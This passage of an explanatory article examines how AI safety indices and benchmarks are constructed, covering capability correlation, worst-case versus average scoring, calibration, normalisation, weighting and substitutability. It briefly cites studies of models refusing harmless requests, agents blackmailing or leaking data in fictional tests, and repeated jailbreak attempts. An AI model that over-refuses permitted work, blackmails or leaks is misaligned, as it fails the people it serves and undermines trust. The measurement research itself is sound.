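Ren and colleagues also caution that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good. A score decided by a coin toss would not correlate with capability either. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused their data to compare nine benchmarks that had passed the capability test. The three jailbreak benchmarks clearly agreed with one another, but many of the others had very low correlations. So these benchmarks measure something other than capability, but apparently not a single property called safety.

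### Results on newer models

The models in *Safetywashing* are now more than two years old. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, and kept 48 of the benchmarks for the main analysis. They grouped the benchmarks by what their builders said they measured, then checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models similarly.

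Capability benchmarks mostly correlated with one another, but safety benchmarks often didn't. Correlations among benchmarks meant to measure refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content were often close to zero or negative. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with one another, though the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The results held for models from before October 2024 and for later ones.

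Scores on BBQ, a popular test of bias, also depend on how well a model reasons. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model, so a company may report progress on bias when its model has only become better at reasoning.

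The similarity of two benchmarks' rankings was better predicted by whether both used a language model as judge than by whether they were meant to measure the same thing. An index that relies on such judges could partly reflect which kinds of answers they score highly.

According to Desai and colleagues, weak agreement between safety benchmarks doesn't prove that they are badly made, since safety may have many unrelated parts. They mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns and which is useful even though the five signs it adds up need not correlate. A safety index could work the same way, but its builder couldn't then cite agreement between the indicators as evidence that they are valid. Each indicator would need its own argument, and leaving one out would change what the index measures.

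Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, according to Desai and colleagues. Li, Fung and colleagues (*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, 2026) found that 24 of 40 benchmarks for AI agents measure safety without checking whether the agent is still useful. A model that refused every request could score very well on many of them.

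Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four agent benchmarks with up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of what an AI agent did and decide whether the agent acted unsafely. Its headline score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that answers "unsafe" every time gets:

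F1 = 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

That beats five of the 21 real models with valid results, although all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The headline score also had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, while the share of safe records that a model correctly passed had a correlation of only 0.16. The same set of answers can therefore track capability or not, depending on the scoring method.

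Low capability can also look like safety. AgentHarm, another of the four benchmarks, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails scores as safer than one that succeeds. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest models in the group, had the best safety score. It may have refused more often than the others or been less competent, and the score can't be used to distinguish the two. If incompetence explains part of the result, a more capable later model could score worse even if it refused just as often.

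It is still unclear how capability relates to the behaviour of newer models. Among 21 models, Wang and colleagues found that the more knowledgeable ones were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44). When they expanded the group to 40, the correlation weakened to −0.16, but there was too much uncertainty to tell whether the relationship had changed. Another correlation, between two of the safety benchmarks, was −0.64 with seven models and 0.02 with 18. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose to use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. Correlations from a handful of models are weak grounds for keeping or dropping an indicator.

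### Averages and worst cases

Most safety indicators are averages. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of 210 safety benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on the share of tests that a model passes, and only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm. But safety often depends on the worst case, because one serious failure can outweigh thousands of good answers and an attacker needs to succeed only once.

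In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. To measure how much inconsistency an average score can hide, they compared how often a model is right on a single try with how often it is right on every repeat and every variant in a family.

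The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They were right every time on only 85.8% of the question families on average, and the least consistent of the five was right every time on 80.5%. All five could solve every family at least some of the time, so they had the ability but did not use it reliably.

These figures don't show how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that had already tripped up at least one model. The exam doesn't test safety either, but the arithmetic applies to safety. If a model succeeds with probability p on each task and its failures are independent, the chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is pⁿ. When p is 97%, that chance is 89% for four tasks and 5% for a hundred. Real failures tend to cluster on particular tasks, so the decline is usually slower, but a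 success rate that looks excellent on one task can still be poor for an agent that does hundreds.

The same reasoning applies to attackers, who can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

where q is the chance for a single attempt. By Gray Swan's estimates for chemical weapons safeguards, q is 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which makes the second look four times as safe. After 50 independent attempts, the attacker's chances would be about 95% and 51%. The second model is still clearly better protected, but neither would stop a persistent attacker reliably. In practice attempts are not independent, and a company may ban someone who keeps trying, so an indicator for determined misuse should measure repeated attempts directly.

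Averaging over different kinds of harm also hides failures. Suppose two models each receive equal numbers of ten kinds of harmful request. One refuses 95% of each kind. The other refuses everything in nine categories but only half of the requests for help with biological weapons. Both refuse 95% on average, though most people would consider the second far more dangerous. Yu and colleagues criticise HarmBench, a well-known benchmark of harmful requests, for reporting a single success rate across very different categories.

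Worst-case measures depend on how hard the testers look. A team that makes ten times as many attempts will usually find more failures, even in the same model. Results are comparable over time only if the effort stays the same or the publisher reports it.

### Overconfidence on a hard exam

The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index includes models' overconfidence on Humanity's Last Exam. The Center and the company Scale AI created the exam as a capability benchmark because models were already scoring above 90% on older benchmarks, as they explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

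Overconfidence matters for safety because people may act on a wrong answer if the model sounds sure. But the exam tests how a model judges its own answers to academic questions, which is only a small part of the problem. The results are weak evidence of whether an agent would recognise that it is about to delete the wrong files.

It is easier to check whether the indicator stays constant when capability rises. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's May 2026 results for the exam. The last column below shows the sum of the two figures for each model.

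| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 97 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 82 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 91 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3 | 79 | 87 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5 | 77 | 82 |
| Nova Pro | 4.4 | 80 | 84 |

The rank correlation between higher accuracy and lower calibration error is 0.81, as high as the correlations for many of the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues found to track capability. It is also 0.81 in an earlier version of the article, which reports results from February and includes some of the same models. The correlation comes from the gap between strong and weak models. Among the four most accurate models in May, Gemini had the highest accuracy and the worst calibration, so the indicator does reflect something besides capability.

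If a model states the same confidence on every question and that confidence exceeds its accuracy, its calibration error is its confidence minus its accuracy, so its accuracy and calibration error add up to its confidence. All eight sums lie between about 82 and 97, as one would expect if every model were very confident about nearly everything. That would explain why the correlation is so high. The better models have lower errors largely because they get more questions right, and it isn't clear that they are also less confident about the rest.

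This also explains why RMS calibration error seemed safe to use in *Safetywashing*, which measured it on MMLU, a much easier exam. On an exam where every model is badly overconfident, even a measure that leaves out the second part of the Brier score tracks accuracy.

The effect on the Risk Index could be large. Suppose a model and its successor both state 90% confidence on every question, but accuracy rises from 45% to 85%. Calibration error falls from 45 to 5. With a weight of one sixth, that alone would lower the index by almost 7 points, though the successor still states 90% confidence when it is wrong. The effect may also reach other indices, since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) lists the Center for AI Safety's benchmarks among its indicators of current harms.

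Errors in the answer key add noise. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that around 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's creators partly confirmed this. When the key is wrong, a model that confidently gives the right answer is scored as overconfident.

The indicator would depend less on capability if it measured the average confidence a model states on the questions it gets wrong. In the example above, that figure would be 90% for both models, so the index would show no improvement in overconfidence.

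## Putting indicators on one scale and weighting them

Even valid indicators can't be added together directly, because they are measured on different scales. A jailbreak success rate is a percentage, the effort needed to break a safeguard is a number of hours, and a reviewer's verdict on a safety plan is a letter grade. Whoever builds the index has to convert these to a common scale and decide how much weight to give each one, and either decision can reverse the index's trend.

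### Three kinds of scale

Numbers differ in how much information they carry. Statisticians classify them by how they can be changed without adding or losing information.

| Scale | What the numbers carry | Permissible changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order only | Any conversion that keeps the order | Letter grades |
| Interval | Order and relative size of differences | Multiply by a positive constant and add another constant | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
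| Ratio | Order, differences and ratios | Multiply by a positive constant | Hours of expert effort |

Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers*, call a statement meaningful if its truth doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. A comparison between two dates is therefore meaningful if no permissible change of units affects whether it is true. "Today is warmer than yesterday" is meaningful in this sense, but "today is twice as warm as yesterday" is not, because 20 °C is twice 10 °C but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 °F and 50 °F.

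Averages of letter grades fail it too. Suppose a company's grade for governance rises from C to B over a year, while its grade for existential safety falls from D to F. Here are three ways to turn the letters into points, all of which keep B above C, C above D and D above F:

| Points for B, C, D, F | Average, first year | Average, second year |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3.5, 3, 2, 0 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
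| 4, 2, 1, 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Whether a company appears to stand still, get worse or improve can depend on how its letter grades are converted to points. The Future of Life Institute uses the conversion familiar from American schools. Its reviewers presumably know that scale and may choose their grades with the points in mind, which would make the gaps between letters less arbitrary. But nobody has established that moving from F to D on whistleblower protection is worth as much as moving from C to B, and differences of a hundredth of a point between two editions of the index depend on such assumptions.

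### Hours, minutes and the choice of a ceiling

Ratio scales carry more information than grades, but a simple average of them can still mislead. Suppose a model's refusal rate for harmful requests falls from 90% to 80% in a year, while the time an expert needs to break its safeguards rises from 1 hour to 7. The arithmetic mean, which adds the two numbers and divides by two, falls from 45.5 to 43.5. The geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the square root, rises from about 9.5 to 23.7.

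| Rule | Unit of time | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Hours | 45.5 | 43.5 |
| Arithmetic mean | Minutes | 75 | 250 |
| Geometric mean | Hours | 9.5 | 23.7 |
| Geometric mean | Minutes | 73.5 | 183.3 |

With the arithmetic mean, the model appears to become less safe if time is measured in hours, but much safer if it is measured in minutes. The geometric mean rises by a factor of about 2.5 with either unit.

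In *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, the economist Heinz Welsch finds the same reversal in real figures. For each of the years 1980 and 1985, Welsch averages Dutch figures for acid pollution, which fell between those years, and nutrient pollution of soil and water, which rose. If the nutrient figure is in kilotons of phosphorus, the average falls from 258 to 255. A kiloton of phosphorus does about as much damage as ten kilotons of nitrogen, so the figure could equally be in kilotons of nitrogen, and the average would then rise from 1,635 to 1,650. The designers of an AI index have a similar choice of units, since they could measure the effort needed to break a safeguard in hours, dollars or number of attempts.

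Builders usually try to get rid of units before they average, a step called normalisation. The two most common methods are:

z-score = (x − mean) / standard deviation

min-max score = (x − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

A z-score gives the distance from the average in standard deviations, while a min-max score places each value between 0 and 1 (or 0 and 100). Both come out the same whether the original figure was in hours or minutes, but both bring in new numbers that someone has to choose. In the example above, suppose the refusal rate stays on its scale from 0 to 100 and the time goes on a min-max scale that starts at 0 hours. If the maximum is 100 hours, the time score rises from 1 to 7 and the average falls from 45.5 to 43.5. If the maximum is 10 hours, the time score rises from 10 to 70 and the average rises from 50 to 75. The model looks safer with any maximum below 60 hours and more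 dangerous with any maximum above 60.

Taking the minimum and maximum from the data avoids this choice but can exaggerate small differences. If every model refuses between 95% and 97% of harmful requests, min-max scaling stretches that two-point gap over the whole range from 0 to 1. One extreme value squeezes all the others together. With z-scores, extreme values weigh more heavily on the index, according to the OECD handbook. The mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum can also change when a new model enters, so Welsch considers scores based on them unsuitable for comparisons over time. Builders can fix these statistics in a base year, but later values may then fall outside the original range.

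Some normalisation methods also fail on interval scales. The OECD handbook combines temperature and humidity for two imaginary countries, dividing each figure by the higher country's value. One country's score rises very slightly over a year if temperatures are in Celsius but falls very slightly if they are in Fahrenheit.

### Which combining rules survive a change of units

Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, worked out which rules give meaningful comparisons for which kinds of data. They borrowed their method from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Apart from the invariance to units, they considered requirements such as continuity (a tiny change in an indicator must not make the ranking jump) and monotonicity (an improvement in any indicator, with the rest unchanged, must count as an improvement overall).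 Under these conditions, as Welsch summarises the result:

| Indicators | Rules that give meaningful comparisons |
|---|---|
| Interval scales, each with its own unit and zero point | None, unless a single indicator decides everything |
| Interval scales with a common unit | Weighted arithmetic mean |
| Ratio scales, each with its own unit | Weighted geometric mean |
| Ratio scales with a common unit | A wide family that includes both means |
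| A mixture of interval and ratio scales, each with its own unit | None, unless a single indicator decides everything |

With ratio scales, changing an indicator's units doesn't change how the geometric mean orders the years. For example, switching one of two indicators from hours to minutes multiplies its value by 60 in both years, which multiplies the geometric mean by √60 in both years.

Showing that nothing else works takes a little more. Replace each indicator by its logarithm. Multiplying an indicator by a constant now means adding a constant to its logarithm, and with independent units these constants can be anything. Whether one year beats another can therefore depend only on the differences between their logarithms and not on the levels. Two improvements in a row must also add up to an improvement. Together with continuity, this forces the boundary between improvements and deteriorations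 to be a flat plane, where

w₁·(change in log x₁) + w₂·(change in log x₂) + … = 0

A weighted sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a weighted geometric mean.

When indicators are on interval scales with independent units, an index builder can stretch the differences on each scale by any amount, so only the direction of a change is meaningful. Suppose one indicator rises and another falls. If this counts as an improvement, it must still count as one however small the gain and however large the loss. By continuity, when the gain shrinks to zero, the loss alone does not count as a deterioration. The index must therefore ignore the second indicator.

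The theorem is a strong argument against averaging raw hours with raw percentages, but the geometric mean has problems too. Its direction can depend on whether an evaluator reports a refusal rate of 90% or a failure rate of 10%, and the theorem doesn't cover that choice because it isn't a change of units. Suppose again that refusals fall from 90% to 80%, but the time to break the safeguards rises only from 1 hour to 1.5. The geometric mean of refusal rate and time rises from 9.5 to 11.0, which suggests more safety. If the evaluator instead measures danger, using the failure rate and the number of break-ins an expert could manage per hour, failures double from 10% to 20% and break-ins fall from 1 to 0.67. Their geometric mean rises from 3.2 to 3.7, which suggests more danger. The results conflict because a geometric mean responds to percentage changes, and the same change in the model's behavior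 cuts refusals by a ninth but doubles failures. The geometric mean also falls to zero if any one indicator does.

Indicators measured in different units can be added together if we know how to convert them to a common unit. Climate scientists can add methane to carbon dioxide because they know roughly how much warming each gas causes. For AI, the common unit could be expected harm, if anyone could estimate how much harm a percentage-point increase in refusals prevents. Without such an estimate, the index's weights determine how much of one indicator counts as equal to a given amount of another.

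### Four ways to set weights

In a weighted arithmetic mean, weights are rates of exchange. If resistance to jailbreaks has a weight of 0.4 and honesty has a weight of 0.2, one extra point for resistance makes up for two lost points of honesty. (The ethics of allowing such trades is a separate matter.)

Most composite indices use equal weights, according to the OECD, and the Center for AI Safety weights its six tests this way. Choosing equal weights is still a judgment, because it makes a point on one test worth the same as a point on any other. It can also hide the lack of a reason for the choice. How much each indicator counts also depends on how the builder groups them. If ten indicators count equally, a topic with five of them makes up half of the index. If the topics count equally instead, as the Future of Life Institute's six domains do, an indicator in a topic of ten counts for less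 than one in a topic of four.

Experts can set the weights instead. In a budget allocation, each expert gets, say, 100 points to distribute among the indicators. The OECD recommends this for at most 10 to 12 indicators because longer lists overtax people. SaferAI's 65 criteria would be far too many for one round, although a nested scheme can break the task into smaller ones. Experts who distribute points are usually thinking about importance, whereas the formula uses their answers as exchange rates. An expert may well believe that jailbreaks matter twice as much as honesty without having any view on how many hours of resistance should offset a percentage point of lies. (At the Future of Life Institute, reviewers weigh the evidence within each domain as they see fit.)

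A statistical method can set the weights instead of people. Principal component analysis, which Ren and colleagues used for their capability score, bases the weights on how the indicators are correlated, and the OECD stresses that such weights don't measure theoretical importance. If the indicators are uncorrelated, the method can't produce weights.

A fourth method, known as "benefit of the doubt", gives each company or country the weights most favourable to it. In the usual version:

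score of company c = the largest possible value of w₁·x₁(c) + w₂·x₂(c) + …

The weights can't be negative, and no company may score above 1 with the weights that c has chosen. The method is attractive because a company with a poor score can't blame the weights. However, if one developer has the best jailbreak resistance in the industry and terrible governance, and another has the reverse, each can put all its weight on its strength and get a perfect 1. The method is also bad at tracking trends. Since it measures companies against the best in the group, everyone's indicators could fall by half without changing any score. The OECD handbook paired this method only with sums, but *Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights* (Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge, 2019) combined it with a geometric mean, partly because that is more robust to rescaling.

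### Why a weight is not the same as influence

Readers tend to assume that an indicator with a weight of 30% determines 30% of the result. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, show how wrong this can be. They measure an indicator's influence by how much the variance of the index would shrink, on average, if one could hold that indicator fixed:

influence of xᵢ = variance of E(y | xᵢ) / variance of y

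Here y is the index, and E(y | xᵢ) is the average index score among units with a given value of xᵢ. If the relationship between the indicator and the index is linear, the influence is their squared correlation.

Paruolo and colleagues illustrate this with a university dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, with equal weights and equal variances. Publication scores are uncorrelated with the other two, but teaching and administration scores have a correlation of 0.7. The influence of publications is then 0.23, against 0.66 for each of the other two. These figures add up to more than 1 because correlated indicators share some of their influence. A researcher on the staff could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as publications, despite the equal weights.

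The United Nations' Human Development Index for 2009 had unequal weights and almost equal influence:

| Indicator | Weight | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 33% | 0.80 |
| Adult literacy | 22% | 0.78 |
| School enrolment | 11% | 0.81 |
| GDP per capita | 33% | 0.84 |

Countries that did well on one of these indicators usually did well on the others, so each indicator produced much the same ranking and the weights were "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, by contrast, some parts were negatively correlated and partly cancelled out. As a result, two groups of indicators with the same weight of 2/7 accounted for very different shares of the variance, about two thirds for one and only about a tenth for the other.

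An AI index could easily have the same problem. In Ren and colleagues' data, truthfulness scores rose with capability while scores that reward a lack of weapons knowledge fell. Averaged together, the two would largely cancel out, and the index would depend mostly on its other indicators. Adjusting the weights doesn't always help. For four of the five indices where Paruolo and colleagues tried this, no set of positive weights could have given the indicators their stated importance. They suggest, among other things, keeping indicators separate when there are serious trade-offs between them.

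Paruolo and colleagues' measure describes differences between countries or companies at one date. For a trend in a weighted sum, the calculation is simpler:

change in index = w₁·(change in x₁) + w₂·(change in x₂) + …

If two indicators have equal weights, but one rises by 38 points in a year and the other falls by 2, the first accounts for 95% of the total movement. Developers improve fastest on problems they already know how to solve, so an index with equal weights can mainly track progress on those problems.

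Correlated indicators also lead to double counting. If an index gives equal weight to an honesty test and two jailbreak tests that always agree, jailbreaks make up two thirds of it. A builder might drop one of the jailbreak tests or halve its weight, but the OECD handbook cautions against doing so because of the correlation alone. In an index of how ready firms were for online business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, but arguably measured different things. Likewise, two jailbreak tests that agree on today's models may disagree on later ones if they cover different attacks.

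Principal component analysis can make double counting worse. Suppose two indicators have a correlation of 0.8 and a third is unrelated to both. The first principal component gives equal weights to the correlated pair and a weight of zero to the third. If the pair are tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge, which both track capability, and the third measures resistance to some new attack, the resulting safety index tracks capability and leaves out resistance to the attack.

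Such an analysis is likely to find capability, because it is the main way in which AI models differ. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that a single component explained most of the variance (67.1%) in a collection of more than 50 benchmarks for AI agents, as in the data of Ren and colleagues. For the individual tasks inside those benchmarks, a single component explained only 32.0%. A good deal of independent information was therefore lost when the tasks were combined into benchmark scores, and statistical weights applied afterwards can't recover it.

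### Averaging ranks instead of scores

Using ranks seems to avoid these problems. A ranking of models by jailbreak resistance is the same whether resistance is measured in hours, minutes or dollars, and it needs no minimum or maximum. Several well-known AI benchmarks combine ranks, often by calculating a model's win rate, which is how often it beats another model on a task.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat such a benchmark as an election in which the tasks vote on the models. This lets them apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. With at least three tasks and three models, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

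- It works for every possible set of rankings.
- If every task puts model A ahead of model B, so does the overall ranking.
- No single task always decides the outcome.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the tasks order A and B, and not on which other models take part.

Win rates break the last condition. Zhang and Hardt give an example with three models and nine tasks. Four tasks rank the models 1, 2, 3, three tasks rank them 2, 3, 1, and two tasks rank them 3, 1, 2. Models 1 and 2 tie for first place with 10 pairwise wins each. Then they add a fourth model, which loses to model 2 on every task but beats model 1 on three of them. Model 2 now leads model 1 by 19 wins to 16, although neither model has changed and nor has their order on any task.

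The theorem proves that this can happen but not how often, and it doesn't apply to averages of scores. So Zhang and Hardt also measured how unstable existing benchmarks were. For 11 benchmarks that combine ranks, they took the top 20% of models and searched for the additional models that would change their order most. On more than half of the benchmarks, some top model could move by at least half the length of the list.

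Researchers added random noise to the answer keys of some tasks in seven benchmarks that average scores. This shrinks the differences between models on a task without changing their expected order, which affects the ranking in the same way as giving the task less weight. Even when no task could lose more than half its weight, some model on the OpenLLM leaderboard could move by 45% of the length of the ranking. Overall rankings were less stable when the tasks ranked models more differently (a correlation of 0.96 for one measure of instability). These figures are worst cases that the researchers searched for, and the benchmarks mostly measured capability. But a safety index is meant to cover very different risks, so its indicators are likely to give conflicting results.

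Using ranks for a trend can produce outright contradictions. Welsch gives an example with three pollutants, where higher means worse:

| Year | Pollutant 1 | Pollutant 2 | Pollutant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Two of the three pollutants increase between years 1 and 2, and two of the three increase between years 2 and 3, so pollution gets worse both times. Yet two of the three are lower in year 3 than in year 1, so the comparisons don't form a consistent trend.

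How common such contradictions are depends on the indicators. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Arrow* that Arrow's theorem is less of a problem in practice than it sounds, because real indicators don't produce every possible set of rankings. They compared models on 57 academic subjects using three measures at a time, and ranked each pair of models by majority vote among the measures. This always gave a consistent ranking with three measures of accuracy, and did so about 81% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Rankings are therefore fairly safe for combining several tests of the same thing, such as different jailbreak benchmarks. They are riskier for combining tests of jailbreaks, honesty and dangerous capabilities, and anyone building such an index should at least check for cycles first.

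### Trying many sets of weights

No method yields the one correct set of weights, so a builder can try thousands of sets and report how often the trend keeps its direction. For each set, a computer draws weights at random from a range that reasonable people might defend, applies them to both years and records whether the index rises. Welsch similarly suggests that where no meaningful index exists, a builder can calculate many indices with different scales and combining rules and show how many improve.

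Take the hypothetical index from the beginning, where resistance to jailbreaks rose from 40 to 80 and the score for how far models are from a serious cyberattack fell from 70 to 40. If w is the weight on jailbreaks, the change in the index is:

40·w − 30·(1 − w) = 70·w − 30

The index rises whenever w is above 3/7 (about 43%). If all weights from 0 to 1 are equally likely, it rises in 57% of draws, which would give little support to a headline such as "AI got safer this year". If the weights range only from 0.4 to 0.6, the share is 86%, so a publisher has to state the range as well as the share. Weights express values and priorities rather than uncertain facts, so the share is not the probability that AI got safer. Varying the weights does cover some of the uncertainty about scaling, because in a weighted sum, lowering the maximum on a min-max scale from 100 hours to 10 has the same effect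 on the trend as multiplying the indicator's weight by ten.

Some recent indices include a basic version of this test. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which scores how prepared governments are for the possibility of sentient AI, compared its ranking under several sets of weights. Equal weights gave nearly the same order as the original ones, with a rank correlation of 0.995. An extreme set still gave 0.957, but it moved ten jurisdictions into a different tier. A high rank correlation therefore doesn't rule out changes that matter to the jurisdictions concerned. It also covers only a single date, and an index whose ranking barely changes with the weights can still have a trend that depends heavily on them.

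Occasionally the weights make no difference to the top of a ranking. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 edition, Anthropic's letter grades are at least as high as OpenAI's in all six domains, OpenAI's are at least as high as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's are at least as high as every other company's. No set of weights on those grades could change the order of the top three. The weights do matter lower down, where Meta is fourth and Z.ai fifth. Z.ai has the better grade for current harms, and it would overtake Meta if that domain made up more than about 44% of the total and the other five shared the rest equally.

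## Whether a gain on one risk can offset a loss on another

When an index averages its indicators, a large enough gain on one can offset any loss on another. Under other combining rules, offsetting the same loss takes a larger gain or is impossible. Substitutability is how far an index lets gains on some indicators offset losses on others, and it depends mainly on the combining rule.

### The trade-off in each rule

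Most common rules are special cases of one formula, which economists call a constant elasticity of substitution function:

index = (w₁·x₁ʳ + w₂·x₂ʳ + … + wₙ·xₙʳ)^(1/r)

The weights w add up to 1, and the exponent r determines how easily one indicator can replace another. For small changes, the exchange rate between two indicators is:

points of x₂ needed per lost point of x₁ = (w₁/w₂)·(x₂/x₁)^(1−r)

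Suppose a company scores 20 out of 100 for keeping its models under control and 80 for refusing harmful requests, with equal weights. If its control score slips a little, the refusal score has to rise by this much to compensate:

| Rule | r | Elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−r) | Refusal points per lost control point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | Infinite | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 0 (as a limit) | 1 | 4 |
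| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.5 | 16 |
| Minimum | −∞ (as a limit) | 0 | No number is enough |

*Aggregation methods* (Caperna, 2023), from a European Commission training course for index builders, gives the example of a country that scores 10 for food, 8.6 for drinking water and 1.4 for sanitation. If the country loses one point on sanitation and gains one on water, its arithmetic mean stays the same, but its geometric mean falls by almost a third.

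Outranking methods, which are outside this family, compare two years indicator by indicator. They add up the weights of the indicators that improved, no matter how much each one improved.

These examples use scores, where higher is safer. The rules give different results for measures of harm, where higher is worse. Suppose AI accidents and deliberate misuse of AI each cause 1,000 expected deaths a year. A year later, accidents cause 500 and misuse 2,000.

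| Rule | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean | 1,000 | 800 | −20% |
| Geometric mean | 1,000 | 1,000 | None |
| Sum | 2,000 | 2,500 | +25% |
| Quadratic mean (r = 2) | 1,000 | 1,458 | +46% |
| Maximum | 1,000 | 2,000 | +100% |
| Outranking, equal weights | – | – | Tie: one risk fell, one rose |

A geometric mean is stricter than a sum for safety scores, because it penalises imbalance, but more lenient for harm, because halving any risk cancels out the doubling of any other. If expected deaths from accidents fell from 10 to 5 while those from misuse rose from one million to two million, the geometric mean would not change, even though total expected deaths would rise by almost a million. A strict index of harm needs a power mean with an exponent r above 1.

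### How Anthropic's score stayed flat

Anthropic's overall score in the Future of Life Institute's index fell by only 0.01 between December 2025 and July 2026, but all six of its domain grades changed.

| Domain | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B | C+ | −0.7 |
| Current harms | C+ | B- | +0.4 |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | B- | +0.4 |
| Existential safety | D | D+ | +0.3 |
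| Governance and accountability | B- | B | +0.3 |
| Information sharing | A- | B+ | −0.4 |
| Published overall score | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |

The changes in letter grades add up to a gain of 0.3 points, so the average of the letters rises from 2.50 to 2.55 while the published score falls slightly. The difference comes from rounding. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic's 2.67 a C+, which is worth 2.3, although a B-, worth 2.7, is much closer. If the institute rounds domain scores down in the same way, a domain score can be up to 0.4 points higher than the value of its letter. In mid-2025, Anthropic had nearly the same overall score, 2.64, and an A- for governance.

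The other rules all show an improvement when applied to the letter grades. The geometric mean rises from 2.33 to 2.45, the lowest grade rises from D to D+, and four domains improve while two get worse. But the lowest grade is for existential safety, where a D+ is not very reassuring. Several reviewers told the Future of Life Institute that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing towards recursive self-improvement, risking an irreversible loss of control".

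Some gains and losses also offset each other within a domain, where outsiders can't trace how. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose in the edition after it retreated from a unilateral pledge to pause development, although one reviewer thought the retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Anthropic's framework has a responsible officer and external reviews of its risk reports. The panel also judged it the most detailed of all, and that detail evidently counted for more than the lost pledge.

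A geometric mean of the domains' letter grades would make most of the index useless, because an F is worth zero and a single zero makes the whole mean zero. The Future of Life Institute gave six of the nine companies an F for existential safety, so Meta, with an overall score of 1.32, would tie at zero with Mistral, with 0.33. Using unrounded scores would reduce this problem, because an F can stand for an average slightly above zero. Mistral has five Fs and a D-, and its overall score is too high for all five to be true zeros. But scores near zero would still dominate the geometric mean. If a company's existential safety score rose from 0.1 to 0.3, its geometric mean would rise by 20%, while its arithmetic mean would rise by only 0.03 points.

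Index builders sometimes replace zeros with a small number. The United Nations Development Programme entered 0.1% for countries with no women in parliament in an index of gender inequality, according to the notes accompanying its *Technical note 1. Calculating the Human Development Index*. Replacing the zero for Meta's F with 0.1 would give Meta a geometric mean of 0.80, and replacing it with 0.01 would give 0.54. The choice of substitute is arbitrary, but it would affect Meta's total more than most real changes in its grades would.

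### The price of a year of life

UNDP's Human Development Index went through a long public argument about substitutability. In 2010 UNDP replaced the index's arithmetic mean with a geometric one, and Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, sets the two formulas side by side:

old index = (L + E + Y) / 3

new index = (L · E · Y)^(1/3)

L, E and Y are the scores for life expectancy, education and income per person, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In *Measuring Wellbeing*, Klugman and Kovacevic (2011) defended the change on behalf of the UNDP office that produces the index. They argued that some substitution is reasonable, because education or money can help a disabled person communicate, but that it has limits, because access to education means little to someone who is starving. They presented the geometric mean, which has an elasticity of substitution of 1, as a compromise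 between unlimited substitution and none. They acknowledged that the index falls to zero if any component reaches its minimum, so they treated the minimums as the levels a society needs to survive.

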